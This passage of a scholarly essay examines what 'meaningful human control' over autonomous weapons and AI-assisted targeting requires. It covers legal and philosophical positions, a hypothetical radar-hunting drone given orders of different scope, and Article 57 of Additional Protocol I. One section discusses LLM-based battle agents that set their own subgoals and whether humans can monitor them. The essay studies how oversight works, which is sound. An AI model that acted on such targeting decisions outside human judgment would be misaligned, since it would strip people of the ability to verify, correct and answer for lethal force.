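The relevant reasons include plain facts, such as whether an object is a tank. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, explains that the conditions can hold even when nobody is operating the system. Calvert also describes a scale, developed for self-driving cars, from people close to the machine, such as the driver, to distant ones, such as designers and regulators. Distant people's reasons bear on why a system follows a strategy, and close people's reasons bear on how the system carries out that strategy. In war, a government's wish to cut off the enemy's fuel would be a distant reason,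 and a crew's wish to wait until a bus has passed would be a close one.

The planner with the radio can satisfy both conditions. Here the "system" is the whole arrangement of aircraft, crew, radio and headquarters. When families move into the warehouse, the system can respond to this reason not to attack because the planner can recall the aircraft. Tracking would fail if nobody was watching the warehouse or the radio broke. Tracing holds because the planner knows what the target is, what the bomb will do and why the attack is worth making.

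The old landmine fails the tracking condition completely. It responds to weight, and a farmer may weigh as much as a soldier. It doesn't respond to distant reasons either, since it works the same way after the government that wanted the field closed has signed a peace treaty. Tracing is harder to assess. An officer ordered the minefield and understood what mines do, so in one sense the explosion can be traced to a person with the right understanding. But that officer understood the field as it was during the war. If the records are lost or the officer is dead, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible.

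The prior-judgment argument seems stronger than it is, partly because evidence of careful planning is mostly evidence for tracing. It shows that somebody understood the attack and decided on it, but not whether the attack could still change if the reasons for it did.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition because the weapons could not follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to their surroundings.

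### Wood's argument from constraints

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks this standard is too strict and argues that people can have meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can guide or stop after launch. Wood says that requiring direct control over each attack would be a "ban in disguise" and would also prohibit anti-missile systems that few people object to.

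Like Roorda, Wood wants people to restrict a weapon in advance, and argues that this can establish control. Some limits are physical. A drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one carrying a single grenade can't bring down a tall building. Other limits concern time and place. If a weapon can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, its users can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are indoors and enemy tanks are still in the field. They can also require several kinds of sensor to agree before it attacks, and program it never to attack anything with certain markings and to switch itself off after an hour.

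Every such choice removes some possible outcomes. The remaining outcomes should be close to what the user wants, in which case the weapon extends the user's will. Wood holds that this is true only if users know the system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do, they act in good faith, and the weapon does not keep learning in the field.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from comparisons with simple objects. In one example, Wood sets an office thermostat to 72°F and leaves it alone. A colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition and could fall ill if the room is too cold. The thermostat can't respond to that reason, so it fails the tracking condition, but Wood thinks it is obviously under control. Even if Wood could change the setting only in the early morning, forgetting about the colleague would be a moral failure and not a loss of control.

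It matters that Wood forgot. Suppose instead that the colleague arrives without warning at noon. Wood now has a good reason to warm the room but can't. Most people in that position would say that they couldn't control the temperature, even though they chose it that morning. Like the landmine, a thermostat that its owner can't adjust keeps carrying out a decision after the reasons for it have changed.

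In another comparison, Wood says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it in a criminally negligent way. That may be right about the gun, but people who demand control over attacks care about who gets hit. If someone can have "meaningful control" with no idea where the bullets will land, the concept is of very little help to a commander deciding whether to approve an attack. Wood's requirement that users foresee the outcomes is much more useful, but it is hard to reconcile with this example.

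The best objection to the comparisons is that simple objects don't have to recognise anything. A grenadier chooses a building and throws a grenade into it. The fragments scatter unpredictably, but around a place the grenadier chose. Wood's own example of an autonomous weapon is one sent to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14. As with the Harpy, the user has chosen only a category and an area. If the software mistakes a certain kind of farm vehicle for a tank, it may do so every time. Unlike the scatter of a grenade, this error is systematic, and the user may have no idea that it will happen.

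Wood could reply that this is a reason to choose the area and the settings more carefully. A user who knows about the weakness can keep the weapon away from farms, and a user who cannot foresee what the weapon will do has not met Wood's conditions. Foresight also does not require knowing how the software works inside. DiNapoli observes that Johannes Kepler described the motions of the planets decades before Isaac Newton explained them. Thorough testing might give users the same kind of knowledge about a weapon.

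The reply works for a short attack in an area that people know well, with a weapon they have tested in similar conditions. Wood is therefore right that control doesn't always require a person watching at the moment of action. The reply gets weaker as conditions move away from the tests. Enemies, unlike the planets that astronomers study, change their behaviour to deceive sensors. The reply also gets weaker as more time passes. Wood includes anti-tank mines among the weapons that people control without oversight and accepts that longer delays call for more precautions, but holds that no distance in time undermines control in itself. That is hard to believe for the landmine, unless the precautions include a device that disables it before the farmers return.

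### Where Wood's defence stops

Wood's argument counts against AI-assisted targeting. The article contrasts weapons that extend a person's will with "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over the decision, and gives AI decision support as the typical example of such systems. In Wood's view, a person who makes the final choice in every attack but simply defers to the machine's recommendation no longer controls anything.

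Wood argues that setting the parameters of an autonomous weapon differs from adopting targeting software, even though an officer who adopts the software also sets parameters in advance and then has analysts act on its recommendations. In Wood's view, a person who launches an autonomous weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand, including the targets, the bystanders and the limits, because there will be no later chance. With decision support, people become involved only after the machine has given its answer.

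This contrast is too sharp. An officer can launch an autonomous weapon without thinking about bystanders, or treat a system's recommendation as a lead to investigate. Wood concedes that not all decision-support systems are will-offloading and that design and training make a large difference. But the argument is still a problem for anyone who defends AI-assisted targeting on the grounds that a person approves each target. Wood's users have control because they worked out in advance what should happen. An officer who approves a target without having done that or examining the target at the time is in much the same position as the operator with the light and the button.

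## Whether the concept then rules anything out

If judgment made in advance is enough for control, it is hard to name a weapon that people do not control. This is the triviality objection to the prior-judgment argument, and it runs as follows:

1. An attack is under human control if some human judgment that shaped it came before it.
2. Some such judgment comes before every attack, because people design, build and launch all weapons.
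3. So every attack is under human control, and a rule that demands human control forbids nothing.

If some prior human judgment is enough for meaningful human control, every weapon meets the requirement, because people design and launch weapons. Even an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on would meet it, since someone decided what turns on the light. Anyone who wants the requirement to rule something out has to deny that "some judgment" is enough and say what else control needs.

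At least one government has come close to accepting that premise. During the Geneva talks of May 2014, a US delegate implied that people would of course control autonomous weapons, because their creators are responsible for programming them. The political scientist Charli Carpenter reported the remark at the time, and legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016) cites it to show how broadly the phrase can be interpreted. Crootof imagines one state that takes meaningful human control to mean informed approval of each thing a weapon does, another that requires only a person who can watch and veto, and a third that considers the original programming sufficient, all of which could sign the same treaty.

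### One order, three sizes

An invented example shows where prior judgment runs out. A commander orders a drone to destroy radar vehicles, the trucks that carry an enemy's air-defence radars from place to place. The drone recognises them by their signals and shape. It can refuel and rearm without a new order, and nobody supervises it after launch. The commander could give this order in three sizes:

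- for ten minutes, over one square kilometre
- for a day, over a province of 10,000 square kilometres
- for a month, over a country of 500,000 square kilometres

Suppose the drone cannot tell an air-defence radar from a weather radar on a truck, and there is one weather truck for every 5,000 square kilometres. The chance of finding one in the single square kilometre is 1 in 5,000, and the commander can look before launching. The province has two on average, and the country has a hundred. The commander may know about the weakness in all three cases, but finding and avoiding a hundred moving trucks for a month is much harder than checking one field.

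*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) discusses a test for this kind of control that the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich proposed. Under this test, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and the outcome would not occur without that order.

The drone meets the "not without the order" condition at every size, because it does not fly unless the commander sends it. This is enough for the triviality objection. But a drone that hits a weather truck outside a school also meets the condition, because it would not have flown without the order either.

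The other condition is harder to meet. Suppose the outcome is that the drone destroys only air-defence radars, with no civilians nearby. For the ten-minute order, the commander may have fresh pictures of two radar vehicles in an otherwise empty field. The vehicles could drive off, but the square contains nothing else to hit, so the drone will almost certainly either destroy the radars as intended or strike nothing.

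Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that commanders must be highly confident that the battlefield matches their picture of it. Under the day-long order, that confidence may have no good basis by the afternoon. Their example is the Harpy, one version of which can search for up to nine hours. In that time, an enemy can move a mobile radar from an uninhabited place to somewhere near a school or hospital. The month-long order covers vehicles that have not yet reached the country, in places where nobody on the commander's staff has looked.

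The order therefore stops controlling individual strikes at some point in the day-long version, when the commander's information is too old to show what is next to each radar. There is no exact cutoff, but if the radars move every few hours, it will happen within a few hours. The size of the area can also mislead, because a day over an empty desert may bring fewer surprises than ten minutes over a market town. Wood, who defends weapons that cannot be recalled, also says that responsible use will require narrow limits on area and time.

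In a 2019 paper on what it calls target profiles, Article 36 explains why the order gives less control over what the weapon strikes. A gunner applies force to a "where and when", having judged that the target is at that place at that moment, while the drone's commander applies force to a "what", and the place and moment depend on what the sensors find. A target profile is the set of conditions under which the weapon strikes, and it only approximates what the user means to hit. The more objects the weapon encounters, the more likely it is that the difference will matter. The user's assumptions are also more likely to fail with older information, a wider area, a longer search, more complex surroundings, and more numerous or more powerful strikes. Almost all of these factors are worse under the month-long order than under the ten-minute one.

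Longer orders can give the commander more control over the result of a campaign, even as they reduce control over each strike. If the commander wants to weaken the enemy's air defences, the ten-minute order may achieve nothing, while the month-long one will almost certainly destroy many radars. This may be why people who agree on the facts disagree about control. The month-long order could satisfy someone who asks whether the force is carrying out its government's aims, but not someone who asks who will be near the radar when it is struck.

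Roff and Moyes foresaw that autonomy might tempt people to stretch the word "attack" until it covers what used to be a whole operation, with the commander knowing too little about any part of it to predict what will happen. They want the requirement of human control to counter this. The month-long order resembles a rule of engagement more than an attack, because it specifies what kind of thing the drone may destroy but not the particular occasions for doing so.

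### Too permissive or too restrictive

Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology, mainly criticise the Dutch "wider loop". They accept that control at the planning stage may be enough when forces know in advance that a target exists and can map it with reasonable certainty. But it is little help with targets that turn up during an operation, and they think it leaves the weapon's autonomy unrestrained after launch, when the state's agents can no longer influence events to fulfil its duty of care to civilians. In 2019, the International Committee of the Red Cross similarly said that the idea of control in the wider loop did not adequately capture what the law requires.

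"Unrestrained" is a little unfair to the Dutch advisers, who held that people lose control once they can no longer predict what a weapon will do. The month-long order probably fails that test. But the advisers accepted the Harpy, so their version of the concept gives no clear reason to reject a search lasting most of a day.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject the opposite extreme, a ban on all autonomy, because it would forbid the Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down incoming missiles and shells and have caused little legal controversy. They argue that any single formula for all weapons and uses will be too permissive or too restrictive. Even a compromise, such as requiring a supervisor with a veto, would suit missile defence but do little to control offensive weapons that act too fast for a supervisor to follow.

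Instead, they start from what people are there to do. As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. As an "accountability attractor", a person is in a position to bear criminal responsibility if the weapon breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", a person makes sure that a machine does not take the decisions about people's lives, bodies and property, including those of enemy soldiers. Control must always serve all of these purposes, but the amount needed can vary. Their earlier report, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, adapts five levels from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

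- Level 1: a person selects and engages the targets.
- Level 2: a program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses among them.
- Level 3: a program selects targets and a person must approve each attack.
- Level 4: a program selects and engages targets while a person supervises and can abort.
- Level 5: a program does all this with no human involvement after planning or activation.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree on exceptions, each written as an "if-then" rule about the mission, the place and how the weapon works. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming objects in an orderly setting, then level 4 may be enough. Level 5 is ruled out unless the limits on space and time are so tight that a person can reliably be said to have chosen the target.

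They apply that exception strictly. They count a salvo fired at one particular line of enemy tanks as level 1, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. But they would not extend the exception to the British Brimstone missile when it searches a "kill box" drawn by an operator. They call this a borderline case and note that an early version of the missile, which could only work this way, did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could pick out the target with a laser. The ten-minute drone might also fail their test, although it should pass if the commander has just seen the two vehicles and nothing else is in the field.

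This scheme answers the triviality objection for autonomous weapons, since it forbids the month-long order and almost certainly the day-long one. It does much less for AI-assisted targeting. Software that offers a list for an officer to choose from is at level 2, which the strict default allows. Software that presents one target at a time for approval is at level 3, which needs an exception. Yet an officer who sees ten targets on one screen may know no more about them than an officer who sees the same ten one after another, because the levels are defined only by what the officer does. Amoroso and Tamburrini deal with the officer's knowledge separately, by requiring software to give understandable information and reasons for its suggestions, and training to cover the software's limits. What the concept rules out in decision support depends almost entirely on those requirements.

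They also partly accept the prior-judgment argument. They would allow level 3 for planned targets because people have already chosen them, so the operator only has to confirm that nothing has since changed that would affect the lawfulness of the attack.

### Crootof's floor

Crootof is less troubled by vagueness. States often find it easier to agree on a broad principle and work out its content later. The law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or cause unnecessary suffering, and both rules settle the extreme cases while leaving room for honest disagreement about the rest. A ban on weapons that nobody can meaningfully control could work the same way. This is a fair answer to the objection that a vague standard must be empty. But even a vague rule has to exclude something, and this one would exclude nothing if states could count programming a weapon as controlling it.

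Crootof therefore proposes an "interpretative floor", under which no interpretation of meaningful human control may weaken the existing duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions. If a guided munition would endanger fewer people than a piloted bomber, for example, a commander should not have to send the bomber just to have a person closer to the attack.

In practice, this floor limits how much control can be demanded rather than setting a minimum, because it rejects any demand that would put soldiers or civilians at greater risk. That limit is sensible, but it does not answer the triviality objection. The state that treats programming as control could respect the floor completely just by obeying laws that already bind it.

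Crootof also doubts that human control can guarantee accountability, as Amoroso and Tamburrini expect it to. A well-informed operator might launch a well-tested weapon that then does something nobody intended. International criminal law requires wilful action, so there may be nobody to convict, even when it is clear who was in charge. Crootof would deal with this through "war torts", a system of international liability that includes compensation for victims. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that compensation cannot replace criminal punishment, because a conviction declares that an act was wrong. Even if they are right, a conviction would still require wilful action. Stricter control would reduce the number of such cases but not eliminate them.

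### How much control people ever had

The opposite worry is that a standard strict enough to rule anything out would also rule out most of the wars people have fought. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) argue this in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They object to a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly calling off the attack.

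They make the Dutch advisers' point about the catapult, that people have long fought without such awareness, and add that a thrown rock can't be called back. The proposed standard would outlaw weapons as old as the sling. And if control in this sense has rarely or never existed in war, its absence can't be what distinguishes autonomous weapons from older ones.

The primer also discusses what control people have over weapons already in use. When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission, and each soldier may have a fraction of a second to decide whether someone in a room is a civilian. Any of these decisions could be the point of human control. By the primer's count, at least thirty countries had defensive systems that could fire at incoming missiles, rockets or planes without anyone pressing a button for each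 one. People control those systems by setting their rules, switching them on and watching in case they need to switch them off.

Horowitz and Scharre conclude that meaningful human control has three parts. People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that they act lawfully. And the weapon's design and testing, along with the operators' training, give them effective control over its use. Nobody needs the complete picture, and people may rely on others' decisions, though not blindly. This standard is easier to meet than the one they criticise, but it still excludes an operator who just presses a button when a light comes on.

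*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, raises a more recent version of the worry. According to the paper, it seems paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them to meet a requirement of control. Crootof gives the example of defence against a missile that arrives before anyone knows about it. Requiring active human thought in that case could needlessly endanger the troops under attack.

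However, a thrown rock is a poor precedent for the drone. The thrower chooses the spot, and the rock is in the air for only a second or two, so what the thrower saw is still true when it lands. Being unable to call it back therefore matters little. It matters far more when a weapon searches all day for a type of object. History shows that control doesn't always require a way to abort, but that doesn't justify the month-long order.

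Defensive systems are a closer comparison because they do select targets by type. Horowitz and Scharre say these systems have operated for decades without raising significant questions about whether they are lawful or appropriate. But they also mention that American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing the pilots. Decades of use without much protest show that people accept these systems, but not necessarily that people control them.

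Roff and Moyes ask how far current practice should shape expectations of control, given that control over existing weapons is already limited. They leave this question for states to negotiate. If practice alone sets the standard, the standard will follow whatever armed forces get used to. A force that had given day-long orders for ten years could cite that history as proof that such orders were acceptable. But a standard that ignores practice may condemn weapons that hardly anyone objects to, and governments will probably refuse to adopt it.

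It is more reasonable to treat past practice as evidence of what people can achieve, while allowing that some of it was bad. Many states have made that judgment about anti-personnel landmines, which were ordinary weapons until those states banned them by treaty in 1997. The Royal Air Force's changes to the Brimstone are a smaller example. New systems can be compared with cases from past wars, but someone still has to decide which of those cases were good.

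### Missing decisions and bad ones

Defenders of distributed control can reply that the triviality objection misrepresents them. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof complains that nobody knows what meaningful human control means in practice. The alternative, distributed control, is more specific than "some judgment came first". It consists of human decisions at particular stages: validating the target, estimating the harm to civilians, and approving the attack. Any of these decisions can be missing or badly made.

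Trabucco's article for the Modern War Institute is similarly specific. A critic of the drone strike it imagines can point to a defective decision. The campaign planner permitted strikes in remote areas, apparently without considering vehicles that were about to leave them. If control meant only that people were involved somewhere in the process, the critic would have no grounds for objecting to that decision.

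This reply also excludes the month-long drone order. Somebody decided that radar vehicles were legitimate targets and somebody approved the mission, but nobody validated any particular vehicle or estimated the harm from striking it. Both omissions are easy to see because NATO's procedures treat validation and harm estimation as separate tasks.

The reply works only if some of the decisions are compulsory. DiNapoli, for instance, lets good work in one role make up for less in another. But if careful design can compensate for a missing validation, a state can always point to some other stage where somebody thought hard, and the requirement again rules out very little.

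In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) offers one way to decide which judgments are indispensable. Davidovic proposes that, at a minimum, human judgment must be a key part of both the explanation and the justification of an outcome. "Explanation" is used in its everyday sense, meaning the factors people would mention first if asked why the outcome occurred.

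Davidovic writes about AI agents built on large language models, which could combine data from many sensors and help manage a battle. Given an instruction such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7", an agent could set its own smaller goals, rank them, direct sensors and decide when to consult a person. Davidovic says it is unclear how far such uses have progressed in practice. The US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 includes plans for agents that help with everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

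Davidovic considers the objection that people exercised their judgment when they developed and tested the agent. Davidovic replies that people need not make every decision, but their judgment can be too far removed from the result to serve its purposes, such as safety or knowing who is responsible. It fails to serve them if neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain why a particular target was hit.

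The drone orders show how this minimum works. Asked why the drone hit a certain truck, the commander who gave the ten-minute order can say, "I saw two radar vehicles in that field and wanted them destroyed." After the month-long order, the answer is that something matched the target profile on the nineteenth day. The commander could still say that the aim was to destroy the enemy's radars, which explains a strike on a real radar reasonably well but not one on a weather truck. That aim also cannot justify the deaths of people beside either vehicle, because nobody had considered them.

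What counts as "key" is debatable, and Davidovic's conclusion that such agents cannot meet the minimum depends on the view that people could not monitor them in real time without another AI system. Davidovic leaves open whether AI-assisted oversight would be enough.

The triviality objection is correct about any standard that counts an attack as under control because people designed the system or a commander chose to use it. A standard is not trivial if it requires someone to have judged the particular target, or an area and period small enough to know well, on information that is still true when the weapon strikes. Whether the day-long order meets such a standard will remain disputed.

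One awkward form of the objection still applies to AI-assisted targeting. If an officer approves a single building at a known address knowing only that software flagged it, the answer to "why this one?" is that something matched, the same answer as for the drone on its nineteenth day. This is true even though the officer seems to be in the position of the commander with the ten-minute order.

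## What the law of war asks of planners, commanders and attackers

An officer who approves an attack on a building because software flagged it relies on judgments that other people made earlier about kinds of target and the software. Whether the law of war permits this depends largely on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The article lists the precautions attackers must take to protect civilians. It does not mention human control, but its wording gives some clues about who must take these precautions and when.

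### Verifying a target and calling off an attack

Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and must not launch a disproportionate attack.

These duties support the prior-judgment argument because they fall on planners, who work before the attack begins, as well as on whoever makes the final decision. In Ekelhof's F-16 example, staff verified the compound before take-off, and the article does not require the pilot to repeat their work.

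States argued about the phrase "plan or decide" when they negotiated the Protocol. Switzerland objected that it might burden junior officers with responsibility that belonged to their superiors, and several other delegations agreed (Jensen 2020, *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*). According to a 1987 commentary that Jensen quotes, a very large majority still wanted one rule for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to decide. So the duty applies both to a general with a large staff and to a lieutenant with one minute to decide, though what is feasible for them differs greatly.

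In its declaration on joining the Protocol, reproduced by the UN agency WIPO, Algeria interpreted "everything feasible" in light of the circumstances, information and means available at the time. This reading protects a commander who acted reasonably on information that later proved wrong. It also raises the standard for forces with better equipment, because checking who is using a building is feasible if a drone overhead could show it.

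A separate paragraph requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack "if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The planners' prior approval may therefore no longer justify attacking a warehouse once the force learns that families have moved into it. Unlike the duty to verify, which falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, the duty to cancel is not assigned to anyone in particular. It is most naturally read as applying to anyone in a position to stop the attack, including a pilot who had no part in planning it.

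The Protocol's definition of a military objective has a similar effect. An object qualifies only if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A school that enemy troops used as a barracks last month may no longer qualify if they have since left.

The phrase "becomes apparent" leaves a gap, because an attacker who stops looking may never learn that anything has changed. Article 57 partly closes this gap with its opening duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, interprets "constant" to mean that people must stay aware of the situation throughout an operation, not only while preparing it. Jensen, a member of the group that wrote the manual, cites this interpretation. It is not binding, but there is no obvious reason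 to limit it to cyber operations.

In AI-assisted targeting, the officer who approves a target decides upon the attack and therefore has a duty to verify the target. The Protocol also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use. A confidence score of 70 percent for a house indicates doubt, although the Protocol does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. Forces sometimes fail to verify a target properly, as at Minab in Iran in 2026.

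Some of the states most involved in this debate have not accepted the Protocol. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed. The treaty therefore did not bind the United States or Iran in the 2026 campaign. Jensen, however, treats the precautions in Article 57(2), which include verifying targets and cancelling attacks, as customary law that binds every state. The US Army lawyer Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), notes that the United States supports many of the Protocol's provisions as custom or as its own long-standing practice. A state outside the treaty still has more room to dispute what the custom requires.

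### How much counts as one attack

The duties to verify and to cancel both apply to "an attack", so it matters how much violence counts as one attack. The Protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", but does not specify their size.

The last required judgment can come earlier if an attack is defined more broadly. If each strike by the drone that hunts radar vehicles for a month is a separate attack, someone must verify each vehicle, and the last required judgment comes shortly before each strike. If the whole month is one attack, the commander could argue that a single check at the start was enough.

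The size of an attack also affects proportionality. Suppose the drone is going to destroy ten radar vehicles, nine in empty country and one beside a school, where the strike will probably kill twenty children. A decent commander would be very unlikely to approve the strike beside the school if it were judged alone. But if all ten strikes are judged as one attack, the expected deaths average two children for each radar vehicle destroyed.

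A commander who wants the wider definition must also accept that if the attack lasts a month, so does the duty to cancel or suspend it. The commander would then have a strong reason to keep watching and to keep some way of stopping the drone, which the month-long order lacks.

The Protocol also rules out some of this stretching. A bombardment is indiscriminate, and so unlawful, if it treats several clearly separate military objectives in a city, town or village as one. Under this rule, a commander may approve a hundred buildings in a city with one signature if staff have checked each of them, but may not treat the district that contains them as a single target. The rule applies only where civilians are concentrated, so it is less help with a drone over thinly populated country.

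The Protocol prohibits attacks that are not directed at a "specific military objective". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2023), reports that lawyers also disagree about what this means for weapons that work from preprogrammed target profiles. Some argue that a class of targets is specific enough, and others that it must be one particular target. If a class is enough, the month-long order has a specific objective from the start, the enemy's air-defence radars. If not, it has none until the drone finds a truck.

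The narrower reading, which is close to Sari's view that verification concerns an actual person or object, fits Article 57 better. The article requires people to verify "the objectives to be attacked", and there is very little to verify about a class of radars except that they are military equipment. Attacks usually go wrong because the particular object in front of the weapon does not belong to the class, or is next to a school.

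### Whether a person has to do the judging

Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but not human judgment, and that a weapon may one day carry out that analysis as well as people do or better. In Jensen's view, the legal standard should be the "best application possible", not the "best application humanly possible".

Jensen argues that whether a weapon can tell military objects from civilian ones is partly a technical question, which states should settle by reviewing each weapon before they use it. Proportionality developed around the standard of a reasonable military commander, but Jensen cites Masahiro Kurosaki's view that nothing ties the rule permanently to commanders. Article 57 also requires attackers who can choose between similar targets to pick the one least dangerous to civilians. Jensen thinks this rule may even favour machines,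 because they can wait and watch for longer than people.

On the duty to cancel, Jensen holds that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence from outside or from its own sensors. This is stricter than one might expect, since the law has never banned artillery on the ground that nobody can recall a shell. A drone that could not recognise a school and that nobody could contact would have trouble meeting Jensen's requirement.

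Jensen also observes, correctly, that states have never agreed that the law requires human involvement in selecting and engaging targets. But they have not agreed that human involvement is optional either, so the lack of consensus leaves the question open and does not show that Jensen's answer is right.

The best reply to Jensen starts from the phrase "those who plan or decide". Only people can owe a duty under this article or stand trial for breaching it. Jensen relies on this point when critics complain that autonomous weapons leave nobody accountable. He answers that responsibility also lies with the commanders who use such weapons and with the people who develop, review and approve them. But if these people are responsible, they also have the duty to verify. They may use a machine to help, as they already use radar, but they still need grounds to believe that whatever the machine hits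 will be a lawful target.

The ICRC (2026) holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Commanders who use an autonomous weapon must therefore assess in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful. This position accepts prior judgment in principle but sets a very high standard for it. The ten-minute drone order can meet that standard, but the month-long order cannot, because nobody could list all the strikes it might lead to.

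Jensen could reasonably answer that if a machine makes fewer mistakes than people do, relying on it may be the most careful choice a commander can make, and insisting that a person decide would get more civilians killed. But somebody has to decide that the machine is reliable enough for the particular enemy and place. Jensen's approach therefore moves human judgment earlier, to the weapons review and the decision to deploy, where people assess how the machine generally performs.

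A judgment of that kind may count as verifying a particular target when the task is narrow and well tested, but it is less convincing for proportionality. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who observes that the law's vague terms leave room for context and let others challenge a commander's decision afterwards. A system would need precisely labelled examples to learn such a rule, and the vagueness makes precise labels almost impossible. Jensen treats this as a technical and conceptual difficulty, not a legal obstacle. Yet if nobody can specify the right answer, it will be very hard to show in a weapons review that a machine gets it right.

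The dispute is about autonomous weapons, but it also affects the officer who approves a flagged building. An earlier ICRC statement, which Jensen quotes and disputes, also covers decision-support systems and says their design and use must enable combatants to make the judgments that the law requires. A screen that shows only coordinates and a score does not meet that requirement. If Jensen is right, the same screen could be lawful as long as the software behind it was good enough, and the officer's approval would be little more than a formality.

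Some in the debate focus almost entirely on the moment of attack. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute" for the user's control during a specific attack, and that autonomous systems may have to work at human speed. The ICRC (2019) called supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" for countering the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. These are reasonable policies, but they go further than Article 57. Under the article, planners may verify a target and attackers must stop if they learn that something is wrong, but no one is required to watch every weapon until it hits.

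### Control as responsible command

Miller proposes defining meaningful human control as the control a commander needs for responsible command. The law holds commanders responsible for their forces without expecting them to fire every weapon themselves. They must train and restrain their forces and report suspected crimes. They can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures. They must also seek reasonably available information, so they can't rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable.

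Miller derives three requirements from this for the design of an autonomous weapon. Commanders must be able to:

- understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and explain this to their forces
- limit at least where and for how long it operates
- investigate why it did something unexpected.

Miller's main example is a weapon that hunts tanks and mistakes civilian vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander can confine it to stretches of road far from towns, use it when there is little traffic, and set up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Closer to a town, the commander may also need to mark hospitals and crowded districts as no-fire areas. Inside the town, these measures may not be enough, and a person might have to supervise the weapon or approve its targets. The weapon also needs advance instructions on whether to carry on or stop if the enemy jams the radio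 link.

A hypothetical example shows why limits of this kind matter. Suppose the weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a tank. On a remote road with five civilian vehicles a night, it would hit a civilian vehicle about once every twenty nights. On a road into town with 2,000 civilian vehicles a day, it would hit twenty a day. No responsible commander could use it on the second road, even though its error rate is the same on both.

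Miller's definition does impose limits, since Miller thinks commanders may have to severely restrict or stop using a weapon whose errors nobody can explain. Miller also deals sensibly with accidents. The first unforeseeable error may not break the law, any more than a fault in a satellite-guided bomb does. But a commander who fails to investigate and keeps using the weapon where the error could happen again may be criminally liable.

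The definition is weaker on how tight the limits must be. The month-long order is limited in time and area, but only to a month and a whole country. Miller would reply that distinction and proportionality determine how narrow the limits must be. That is fair, but these duties depend on what counts as one attack, and Miller bases the commander's obligations on control over the "whole military operation or attack" without distinguishing between the two.

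Replacing soldiers with machines creates a deeper problem, because soldiers can question their orders. A lieutenant ordered to destroy radar trucks can report that one of them seems to belong to the weather service. A gunner can ask whether headquarters knows about a nearby school. The law supports them, because soldiers have their own legal duties and can go to prison for breaking them. The commander's judgment has therefore rarely been the last one. When a machine takes the place of the lieutenant and the gunner, the commander gives the same kind of order, but nobody is left to question it. The doctrine of command responsibility also fits less well, because a machine cannot commit the crime for which a commander would share responsibility.

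AI-assisted targeting has an advantage here because an officer can question the software's output and the crew can question the officer. Because weapons that need a person's approval are already in common use, Miller sets them aside, but the proposed requirements could apply to targeting software with little change. A commander should know how often the software flags the wrong building, and be able to limit what staff use it for and find out why it made a mistake.

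### "Meaningful human command"

*Meaningful Human Command*, by Adam Hepworth and three colleagues, goes further and would replace "control" with "command". It takes the term "meaningful human command" from a 2023 paper by the researcher Kate Devitt but gives it a different meaning, based on mission command, the leadership style most Western armies claim to practise. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result wanted and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result. Armies call this "disciplined initiative". Hepworth and colleagues want commanders to treat machines in a similar way, partly because constant supervision depends on radio links that an enemy can jam.

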